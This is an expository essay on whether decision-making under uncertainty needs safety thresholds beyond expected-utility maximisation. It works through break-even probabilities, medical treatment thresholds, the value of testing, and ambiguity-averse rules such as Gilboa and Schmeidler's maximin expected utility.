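# Safety thresholds in decision theory: does acting under uncertainty need a rule beyond expected-utility maximisation?

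## The decision problem and what "safe enough" can mean

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. Its standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest total. A safety threshold is any level of probability, support or risk that a conclusion must meet before an agent may act on it. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent that maximises expected utility also needs such a threshold, given that its model of the world, its estimates or its values may be wrong.

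In the standard example used here, an agent (a person, a firm or a ministry) can either go ahead with a project or hold back. Going ahead gains 10 if the project is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not. Holding back gives 0 either way. The agent is 99.5% sure that the project is safe. Is the 99.5% all the agent needs to know, or should it also ask how good its grounds for that figure are, and whether it may take a one-in-200 chance of losing 1,000 at all?

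### The expected-utility calculation

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) gave such problems their usual form. An *act* is something the agent can choose, a *state* is a way the world might be, and an *outcome* is what the agent gets from an act in a given state. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away, and the outcome depends on whether the egg is rotten. The standard example is simpler because it has no equivalent of the saucer, so the agent has no easy test and must choose based on what it already believes.

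The last parts of the decision problem are the agent's credences and utilities. A *credence* is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, and a *utility* measures how much the agent values an outcome.

| | Safe (credence 0.995) | Not safe (credence 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act A, with states S₁ to Sₙ and the outcomes O₁ to Oₙ that A would have in them, is

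EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ).

Going ahead has an expected utility of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 9.95 − 5 = 4.95. Holding back has an expected utility of 0, so the agent goes ahead.

The utilities here are measured through gambles, not in money, following Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Similarly, the −1,000 means that the agent would be indifferent between going ahead and holding back at a credence in safety of about 0.99 (the break-even probability), so the utilities already include its dread of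 the bad outcome.

One argument for maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. If the agent faced the standard example many times, with independent risks, its average gain from going ahead would almost certainly be close to 4.95. But many decisions come only once, and some losses leave the agent unable to continue. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, describes an investor who can put everything into a startup that has a 20% chance of paying back tenfold. The expected return is double the stake, but an investor who puts everything into ten such startups in a row will go bankrupt with a probability above 0.9999998.

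Representation theorems offer a justification for maximising expected utility that doesn't depend on repeated choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A (transitivity). However bad an outcome is, the agent would accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for some gain (continuity). Mixing each of two lotteries, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery doesn't change the agent's preference between them (independence). They proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Savage did not assume that the agent starts with probabilities.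 He derived both a utility function and a single probability function, which represents the agent's credences, from preferences over acts that obey his axioms.

Savage's counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle. A businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would, should buy it without waiting to find out. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage meant this as an informal idea that motivates two of his formal postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory uses the name for only one of them, the postulate that a state in which two acts have the same outcome should make no difference to the choice between them.

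Several rivals of expected utility reject this axiom, and the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 how common preferences can violate it. Suppose one ticket is drawn from 100. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people now choose the larger prize. Yet in each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Under expected utility, both choices therefore depend on whether 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0), so no utilities can favour the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second.

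A common defence of the switch is that a 1% chance of nothing matters more when it removes a certainty. Someone who wants a safety threshold may similarly give the last increase in probability needed to reach "safe" more weight than its size alone would justify. Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows such preferences by keeping essentially all of Savage's axioms but replacing the sure-thing principle with a weaker one.

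Even someone who accepts every axiom can conclude only that an agent's preferences ought to be consistent. Savage described his theory as a code of consistency for the person applying it, not a system of predictions about the world. An agent could coherently assign safety a credence of 0.995 or 0.5, and the theorems don't determine which fits the project.

### Apparent and real safety

An act's *apparent safety* is how safe it is according to the agent's own model, estimates and values. Its *real safety* is how safe it is given how the world works and what is in fact valuable. *Risk and uncertainty*, a textbook summary for engineers from Oxford University Press, similarly distinguishes objective risk, which depends on how likely the harm is, from subjective risk, which depends on what people believe. Real safety can be a matter of degree. A pump that breaks down once in every 200 runs has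 a real chance of failure of 0.005 on any given run, whatever its operator thinks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* draws a related distinction between what an agent ought to do given the facts, given its beliefs and given its evidence, and illustrates it with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will bring partial relief. One of B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0, and A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best. If she instead picked the drug most likely to be the right one given all the facts, she would choose B or C and have a 50% chance of killing the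 patient.

An action can seem safer than it is because the agent's model of the world is wrong. Hansson (2006) recounts in *Safe Design* that the Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. In the standard example, a much smaller error is enough to make going ahead the wrong choice. If the real chance of safety is 0.98 instead of 0.995, the expected utility of going ahead is 9.8 − 20 = −10.2. Savage's remedy for an incomplete model was to add states. A cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette should count four states of the world instead of two. This works for any doubt the agent can put into words, but the decision table will have no column for a danger the agent has never thought of. Savage admitted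 that he could not formulate criteria for choosing which small part of the world to model.

An agent can also have the facts right and the values wrong. Suppose the bad outcome in the standard example is three times as bad as the agent thinks. Then going ahead is worth 9.95 − 15 = −5.05, with every credence unchanged. Or suppose a project slightly benefits people and massively harms the animals of some species. An agent that gives those animals no weight will rate the project as safe, and if the animals do matter, further research into the project's physical effects won't correct the rating.

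An agent that scores many options with imperfect estimates and picks the highest-scoring one will tend to pick an option it has overrated, even if its estimates are too low as often as they are too high.

A prudent decision can still end in disaster. Suppose that the real chance of safety is 0.995 and the agent takes on 200 such projects. On average, 199 succeed and one fails, for a net gain of 1,990 − 1,000 = 990. When the failure comes, the agent has acted prudently and had bad luck. If the real chance is 0.98, four of the 200 fail on average, and the agent gains 1,960 but loses 4,000, a net loss of 2,040. In this case, going ahead only looked prudent, even for the 196 projects that succeeded.

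A single result gives the agent little evidence about which of these situations it is in. A failure is four times as likely when the real chance of safety is 0.98 as when it is 0.995. A success is almost equally likely in both cases, so a short run of successes is very weak evidence that apparent safety is real. Blame is a separate matter, and depends on the agent's beliefs and evidence. If Jill prescribes drug B and it happens to cure the patient, she has still acted recklessly.

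### Where a threshold can apply

A threshold can apply to beliefs, to possibilities or to acts.

Applied to beliefs, it concerns how well the evidence supports the 0.995. The figure might summarise thousands of trials or be a guess, and the expected utility is 4.95 in both cases. Savage wrote that people feel "sure" of some of their probabilities and "unsure" of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other device he knew made the difference less vague. Giving the agent probabilities about its probabilities does not help, an objection Savage credited to Max Woodbury. If the agent thinks the chance of safety is equally likely to be 1 or 0.99, the average is still 0.995 and the decision is the same. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that the agent consider several probability functions, discard those that fall below a threshold of confidence, and then choose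 the act whose lowest expected utility across the rest is highest. If one of the remaining functions puts the chance of safety at 0.98, the agent holds back, because acting has an expected utility of −10.2 under that function and holding back has 0. *Safety and decision-making*, a study of engineering practice, supports the general idea that an adequate concept of safety has to include the reduction of uncertainty as well as a low estimate of risk.

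A threshold applied to possibilities sets how probable a state must be to enter the expected-utility calculation. With a cut-off of 1%, the agent ignores the 0.005 chance of harm and values going ahead at about 10. It would do the same if the possible loss were a million, although the full calculation would then give roughly −4,990. Philosophers who defend ignoring small probabilities mostly want to stop minute chances of astronomically large outcomes from determining every decision. In the standard example, though, the only danger is a small chance of harm, so the cut-off removes all of the danger from the calculation.

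A threshold applied to acts limits how risky an act may be, however large its benefits. An agent that may not accept more than a 0.1% chance of disaster must reject any act that exceeds this limit, even if success were worth 1,000 and the expected utility of going ahead were 990. Almost nobody could keep to a limit of zero. Savage remarked that a person who crosses the street to greet a friend does not treat death as infinitely bad. Engineers set limits of this kind when they use safety factors. By their calculations, a bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The limit applies to the design, but much of the reason for it is doubt about the engineers' own beliefs. Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover, including an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

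A threshold can make an agent less careful. The 1% cut-off on possibilities does so by removing the agent's only reason to hesitate. A threshold on beliefs can make an agent more or less careful. On the same evidence, an agent will hold back more often if it counts only well-supported assurances of safety, and go ahead more often if it counts only well-supported warnings. The consequences of holding back also matter. There are none in the standard example, but a health ministry that delays a vaccine until no doubt remains accepts the deaths that the disease causes in the meantime.

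## The view that expected utility already sets the threshold

An agent that maximises expected utility already has a safety threshold, because the sizes of the possible gain and loss determine how sure it must be before it acts. On this view, the agent needs no separate rule for deciding when an action is safe enough.

Let G be the gain if the project is safe, L the loss if it is not, and p the agent's credence that it is safe. Going ahead has an expected utility of p × G − (1 − p) × L, and holding back has 0. The two are equal when p × G = (1 − p) × L, and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

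p = L / (G + L).

In the standard example this is 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990. The agent's credence of 0.995 is higher, so it goes ahead. The larger the loss, the surer the agent must be. With the gain fixed at 10, the figures are:

| Loss if not safe | Break-even probability | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 1 in 101 |
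| 10,000 | 0.9990 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99999 | 1 in 100,001 |

If going ahead with a safe project gains 10, an agent that is 99.5% sure of safety should go ahead when the possible loss is 1,000 and hold back when it is 10,000. The decision switches at a loss of 1,990. If holding back also meant a loss of 5, whether or not the project was safe, then with a possible loss of 1,000, going ahead would be 15 better than holding back if the project was safe and 995 worse if it was not. The break-even probability of safety would fall to 995/1,010, or about 0.985.

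An extra threshold can change the decision only by making the agent choose an option it expects to be worse. If the agent in the standard example required a probability of 0.999, it would give up an expected gain of 4.95. If it accepted 0.98, it would sometimes go ahead at an expected loss. A single threshold for every decision would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. An agent that always required 99% certainty would refuse to risk 10 to gain 10 when it was 98% sure of success, but would risk a million for the same gain when it was 99.5% sure. Defenders of expected utility add that an agent with an extra threshold may make a series of choices that leaves it worse off whatever happens.

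The argument also applies to one-off decisions. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, imagine 1,000 people drowning. One plan is certain to save one of them, chosen at random, and the other has a 1% chance of saving them all. The second plan will probably save nobody, but it gives each person a 1% chance of survival instead of 0.1%, so all 1,000 would want the rescuer to choose it. A rescuer who acted only on plans likely to work would make each person ten times less likely to survive. The case is harder if everyone knows in advance whom the first plan would save, since that person would prefer it.

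An agent who refuses to estimate probabilities still faces the threshold. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 2*, describes a gardener who wants to go for a walk but has heard in the pub that deer are eating people's gardens. If saving the garden from certain destruction is worth ten walks to her, she should go only if the chance of deer is below 10%. She may think that nobody can estimate this chance, but she still has to go or stay, and in doing either she treats it as above or below 10%.

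### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors often have to decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. They may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is fairly unlikely, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that a lung lesion is cancer before they start chemotherapy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* (2023) uses these cases to show how the probability of disease required for treatment depends on the harms of treating and of not treating.

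The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a formula for this probability in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as

Pₜ = 1 / (1 + B/H) = H / (H + B),

where B is how much better off treatment makes a patient who has the disease, and H is how much worse off it makes a patient who doesn't. This is the break-even probability in different letters. Treating the patient corresponds to going ahead, and the disease corresponds to the safe state, because that is the state in which treatment pays off. If treatment does 49 times as much good to a patient with the disease as it does harm to one without it, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 1/50, or 2%.

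Djulbegovic and colleagues work through a case in which the diagnosis is already certain. The question is whether patients who have had a blood clot and finished 6 to 12 months of treatment should continue with the blood thinner rivaroxaban. In a trial, clots came back in 7.1% of patients on a placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of 81.2%. The drug also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. Every patient who takes the drug runs this added risk, so the formula changes slightly. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when 0.812 times the patient's risk of another clot exceeds 0.048, which means a risk above 5.9%. A patient with the average risk of 7.1% should therefore continue.

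The threshold falls to 4.4% for patients who consider a bleed three quarters as bad as a clot, which is roughly what most patients think. For those who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the threshold is 0.3%. Two patients with the same medical risk can therefore have good reason to make different choices.

Doctors' own thresholds for treatment can be far above the calculated ones. For tuberculosis of the lungs, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found a calculated threshold of about 2–3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below a 20–50% probability of disease. A threshold of 20% would make sense if the benefit of treating a sick patient were only four times the harm of treating a healthy one. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about other deaths.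 In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the professionals' intuitive threshold was 52.5%.

A defender of expected utility can say that the doctors are making a mistake, or that the calculation leaves out something they care about. The second reply is risky because, if defenders can always adjust the utilities to match what doctors do, the calculation can never show that a doctor is too cautious. To guide decisions, the utilities must come from something other than the choice in question, such as patients' answers about how many bleeds they would accept to avoid a clot.

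### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated whether scientists also need a threshold. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they do. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. He concluded that value judgments are part of science itself.

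Richard Jeffrey agreed that the required confidence depends on how much harm an error would do, but argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities and leave each user to decide, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor might want to give to children and a vet to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is 99.5% likely to be clean, and the harm from a contaminated batch would be 100 times the benefit of a clean one for monkeys and 10,000 times for children. Using the vaccine is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is clean exceeds about 99.0% for monkeys and 99.99% for children, so the vet should use it and the doctor should not. A scientist who simply declared the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them.

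Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, where electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

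Jeffrey can use expected utility to answer Rudner in part. Whether to keep improving an estimate is itself a decision, and the agent can stop when more work would no longer raise expected utility. But the agent must take some numbers as given to make even that decision.

Rudner's argument is stronger when one person estimates the risk and another acts on it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. An adviser who must call a risk "low" or "high" has to decide where one ends and the other begins. An agent that makes its own estimates and decisions can avoid this step by using a 0.995 probability of safety directly in the calculation instead of rounding it up to "safe".

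### Checking first

The agent in the standard example can only go ahead or hold back. If it can also test the project, testing is one more act with an expected utility. With a perfect test, the agent would go ahead only if the project was safe, which has an expected utility of 0.995 × 10 = 9.95. Going ahead without the test has an expected utility of 4.95, so the test is worth up to 5, which is the expected loss it removes (0.005 × 1,000).

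When a test is available, a probability of safety above the break-even point is not enough to justify going ahead without testing. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, replaced their single threshold with two. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. Suppose a perfect test in the standard example costs 2. The agent should hold back if its credence in safety is below 0.2, because the expected gain from testing is then less than 2. It should go ahead without testing above 0.998, because the expected loss that the test would prevent is then less than 2. At 0.995, it should test, even though its credence is above the break-even probability.

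An imperfect test is worth doing only if some result would change the decision. In *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) give an example for this disease, which kills almost everyone who goes untreated. In their example, doctors should treat if the probability of disease is above 2%, and a negative test cuts the odds of disease to a tenth. A patient whose probability was 20% before the test still has a probability of about 2.4% after a negative result, so the doctor should treat either way. Boyles and colleagues use a chart to estimate the pre-test probability above which a negative result would not change the decision. They read it as 20%, but calculation gives about 17%. They note that the test may still be useful for other reasons, such as detecting drug resistance.

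Suppose a test in the standard example raises an alarm for half of all unsafe projects and 30% of safe ones. After an alarm, the agent would still have a credence of about 0.992 that the project is safe, so it would go ahead anyway and the test would be worth nothing. A test that raises an alarm for 90% of unsafe projects and 10% of safe ones is worth about 3.5.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, recounted in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024). Someone betting on a horse could work out its chance of winning from the jockey's identity alone, or from many other facts as well. Ayer asked why, if each probability is correct relative to its evidence, it is better to rely on the one based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Savage had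 all found versions of Good's answer before him.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent that acts without the evidence has to pick one act for every result the test might have had. An agent that sees the result first can pick the best act for each result, and it is free to pick the same act every time, so it can't do worse in expectation. In symbols, if V(A, e) is the part of act A's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is e, then

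Σₑ max_A V(A, e) ≥ max_A Σₑ V(A, e).

With the perfect test in the standard example, going ahead contributes 9.95 to expected utility if the result is "safe" and −5 if it is "not safe", while holding back contributes 0 in both cases. Choosing the best act for each result gives 9.95 + 0 = 9.95. Going ahead regardless gives 9.95 − 5 = 4.95. Choosing the best act for each result and choosing the best single act in advance give the same expected utility only when one act is best whatever the result.

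Good's theorem assumes that gathering the evidence takes no money or time, forgoes no other opportunities, and does not change the thing the agent wants to know about. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates the last condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when Abbott asks whether it is, says he has already lit it to make sure. The theorem also assumes the agent is certain that it will update its credences correctly and then maximise expected utility. Someone who expects to misread the result may have good reason not to look. And the theorem concerns expectations, so an unlucky test result can still lead the agent to abandon a safe project.

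A less obvious condition is that the possible results must not overlap. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A quick glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones, with the true position in the middle. If the hand is at 53, the agent is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. A glance therefore always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look twice as likely as the right one. Now an agent is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. If it looks first, it will buy the losing bet, so it would do better not to look, even though looking is free. The example depends on a disputed account of what people learn from a glance, and it has little bearing on a test with a clear pass or fail. When the evidence shifts the agent's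 credences without making anything certain, the theorem can still hold, as Graves (1989) showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

### Doubt about models and dislike of risk

An agent unsure which model of the world is right can treat each model as a hypothesis and average over them. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 in a model on which the chance of safety is 0.999, and 0.1 in one on which it is 0.959. The average is 0.995, as in the standard example. Going ahead has an expected utility of 8.99 if the first model is right and −31.41 if the second is, and weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 4.95 again. The agent should go ahead as long as its credence in the pessimistic model is below about 22%. Under Jeffrey's general rule for two acts, the agent multiplies the advantage of the first act over the second under each hypothesis by its credence in that hypothesis, adds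 up the results, and chooses the first act if the total is positive. The rule requires a list of hypotheses that covers every possibility, so it gives no weight to hypotheses nobody has thought of.

The choice depends only on the average, but how far the models disagree affects how much further information is worth. If the agent could learn which model was right, it would go ahead only under the first, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 8.99, or about 8.09. The information is therefore worth up to 3.14. If both models gave 0.995, learning which was right would be worth nothing. A defender of expected utility can therefore say that it matters whether 0.995 is a guess or the result of long study, because a guess usually gives the agent more reason to investigate. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a guess should also make the agent more cautious when it has to act at once.

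Decision theorists usually account for dislike of risk through the shape of the utility function. Jeffrey points out that someone who thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on should accept an even bet of $1 on it, but perhaps not one of $1,000. Losing $1,000 can hurt a person of moderate means more than winning it would help. Economists represent this with a curved utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

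The curve can change the decision. Suppose the gain of 10 and loss of 1,000 in the standard example were in dollars, and the person choosing had savings of $1,050. If her utility rose in proportion to her wealth, the break-even probability would be 0.990, so she should act at a credence of 0.995. If her utility rises with the logarithm of her wealth, the break-even probability is about 0.997, and at the same credence she should hold back. The standard example is already in units of utility, so it needs no such correction.

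The economist Matthew Rabin showed that curvature cannot plausibly explain every kind of caution. As Ahmed and Salow describe his result, if a person's utility function curves in this way and she always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, she should also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would want to be that cautious. A defender of expected utility can accept the result and conclude that people should take more small bets, since losing $100 makes little difference to most people's lives. But someone who thinks it reasonable to refuse the small bet needs another account of risk.

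### One credence function, one utility function and no mistakes

The agent can compare its credence with the break-even probability only if it has a single credence. Jeffrey noted that the most influential school of statistics in his day saw no good grounds, in many cases, for assigning any probabilities to hypotheses. Abraham Wald, a leading member of that school, proposed that the experimenter choose the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey thought this absurdly pessimistic as a general policy, since it amounts to assuming that nature is out to harm each experimenter. Yet he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, and wrote that there was still no account of when.

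Carlsmith's gardener example doesn't fill this gap. If she stays at home, her choice is consistent with a 1% chance of deer and a garden worth 150 walks, but also with a 10% chance and a garden worth 15. Her other choices may narrow down the combinations, but they can't show that her credence fits the evidence. If an agent's evidence leaves open a chance of safety of either 0.98 or 0.999 and gives it no way to weight the two, the break-even probability, which lies between them, doesn't settle the choice.

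The agent also needs a single utility function, which fixes how much gain makes up for a given loss. A health service that writes one guideline for rivaroxaban has to choose one threshold for patients whose values imply thresholds anywhere from 0.3% to 5.9%. An individual patient who doesn't know how bad a serious bleed would be for her has the same difficulty.

Even with the right credences and utilities, the agent has to calculate correctly, and the margin for error shrinks as the stakes rise. In the standard example, the decision changes if the credence is too high by half a percentage point or the loss is twice as large as the agent thinks. With a possible loss of a million, the agent should go ahead if the chance of harm is 1 in 200,000 and hold back if it is 1 in 50,000, so it has to tell the two apart.

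## The view that a probability must be well supported before it counts

An agent that maximises expected utility and has to act at once treats a credence of 0.995 the same whether it comes from thousands of trials or from a guess. Some decision theorists think this is a mistake. They hold that a probability should count in a decision only if the evidence supports it well enough, and that an agent whose evidence does not single out one probability function should work with a set of them.

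### Ellsberg's urn and Hill's patients

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, discussed choices that many reasonable people make but that no single probability function can explain. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random, choosing first between the top two bets below and then between the bottom two.

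| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each time, they take the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

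Suppose a person who chooses this way has a single probability function P. Preferring "red" to "black" means that P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore that P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. A curved utility function can't explain the choices, because every bet has the same two outcomes, $100 or nothing. Suspecting that someone has put very few black balls in the urn can't explain them either, since a person who believed that should choose "red or yellow" the second time.

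The usual choices also violate the sure-thing principle. In each choice, a yellow ball pays the same under both bets, so that payoff should not affect which bet the person prefers. Allais's example has the same structure, but people there know all the probabilities, whereas here they appear to be reacting to not knowing them. Ellsberg thought that many people who choose this way do so deliberately and would not wish to change. They act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not expect the worst.

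A defender of expected utility can answer that nothing in the description favours black over yellow, so the person should give each colour a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent in both choices. On this view, a strict preference for the known chances is an error, however common.

That answer is harder to accept outside the laboratory. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) describes a doctor with two patients who may have a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The doctor's credence that the patient has the disease is 2/3 in both cases. All the tests support this figure for one patient, but the evidence for the other is contradictory, and 2/3 is only the doctor's best guess. If the patients are otherwise alike, a doctor who maximises expected utility must recommend the same treatment for both. Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable to be more cautious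 with the second patient. He makes the same point about flood defences. Our regional climate forecasts are shaky, but a government that maximised expected utility would have to build the same defences here as in a world with a stable climate and long records, if the best-guess probabilities of flooding were the same in both.

A defender of expected utility can recommend further tests for the second patient, but the doctor may have to decide without them.

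### Discarding unreliable probability functions

*Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin 1988, first published in 1982) starts from a similar case. Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and considers them evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. She gives each player in all three matches a 0.5 probability of winning, so if she maximised expected utility, she would value the same bet equally in each. Gärdenfors and Sahlin think that she could reasonably bet on the first match and refuse the same bet on the others.

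Under their rule, the agent discards any probability function whose reliability, given the agent's evidence, falls below a chosen level. It then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility across the remaining functions is highest (maximin expected utility).

Suppose the agent in the standard example judges some of the possible chances of safety as follows. The table leaves out chances above 0.995 because they never give the lowest expected utility.

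| Chance of safety | Reliability | Expected utility of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 1 | 4.95 |
| 0.993 | 0.8 | 2.93 |
| 0.985 | 0.5 | −5.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | −40.5 |

If the agent requires a reliability of at least 0.7, it keeps the probabilities 0.995 and 0.993. The lowest expected utility of going ahead is then 2.93, so it goes ahead. If it requires a reliability of only 0.4, it must also consider 0.985, and it does not go ahead.

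The agent uses the reliabilities only to rank the functions and decide which to leave out. If the reliabilities were weights, the agent could average the functions and return to a single credence. As it is, a function that only just meets the required level can settle the decision alone, while one that narrowly misses it has no influence. Someone whose estimate of a function's reliability moved from 0.39 to 0.41 might therefore reverse a decision, and it is hard to see why so small a change should matter so much.

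### Maximin expected utility over a fixed set

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave maximin expected utility the kind of foundation that Savage had given expected utility. Their paper appeared in a journal in 1989. They suggest that a person who knows too little about an urn to settle on one probability function considers a set of them, and, being averse to uncertainty, judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If C is the set, the value of an act A is

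V(A) = min EUₚ(A), over all p in C,

where EUₚ(A) is the expected utility of A calculated with the probability function p.

This fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's example. Let the set contain every probability function that gives red a chance of 1/3 and black a chance from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for "red" and 0 for "black", so the person chooses "red". In the second choice, the lowest chance is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", so the person chooses "black or yellow".

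Gilboa and Schmeidler use Ellsberg's example of two urns with 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while urn B has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People are often indifferent between betting on red and on black from the same urn, but would rather bet on either colour from urn A than from urn B. Suppose a person can combine the two bets on urn B, so that a coin toss after the draw decides which one pays. Whatever colour is drawn, the chance of winning is 1/2, the same as with urn A. The combination removes the uncertainty about the odds, so someone who dislikes that uncertainty will prefer it to either bet alone. The independence axiom forbids this preference, because it requires a person who is indifferent between two bets to be indifferent between each of them and any mixture of the two.

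Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only for mixtures with an act that has the same outcome in every state, since such a mixture can't protect the agent against anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if an agent ranks two acts equally, it ranks a mixture of them at least as high as either. Their other axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and a requirement that the agent rank one act at least as high as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. They proved that an agent's preferences meet all these conditions if and only if there is a utility function and a set of probabilities such that the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over that set.

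In the standard example, suppose the set contains all chances of safety from 0.985 to 0.999. The expected utility of going ahead then ranges from −5.15 to 8.99. Holding back gives 0 whatever the chance of safety, which is better than the lowest value for going ahead, so the agent holds back. When holding back is worth 0, the agent should go ahead under this rule only if every chance of safety in the set, not just a single credence, is above the break-even probability of about 0.990.

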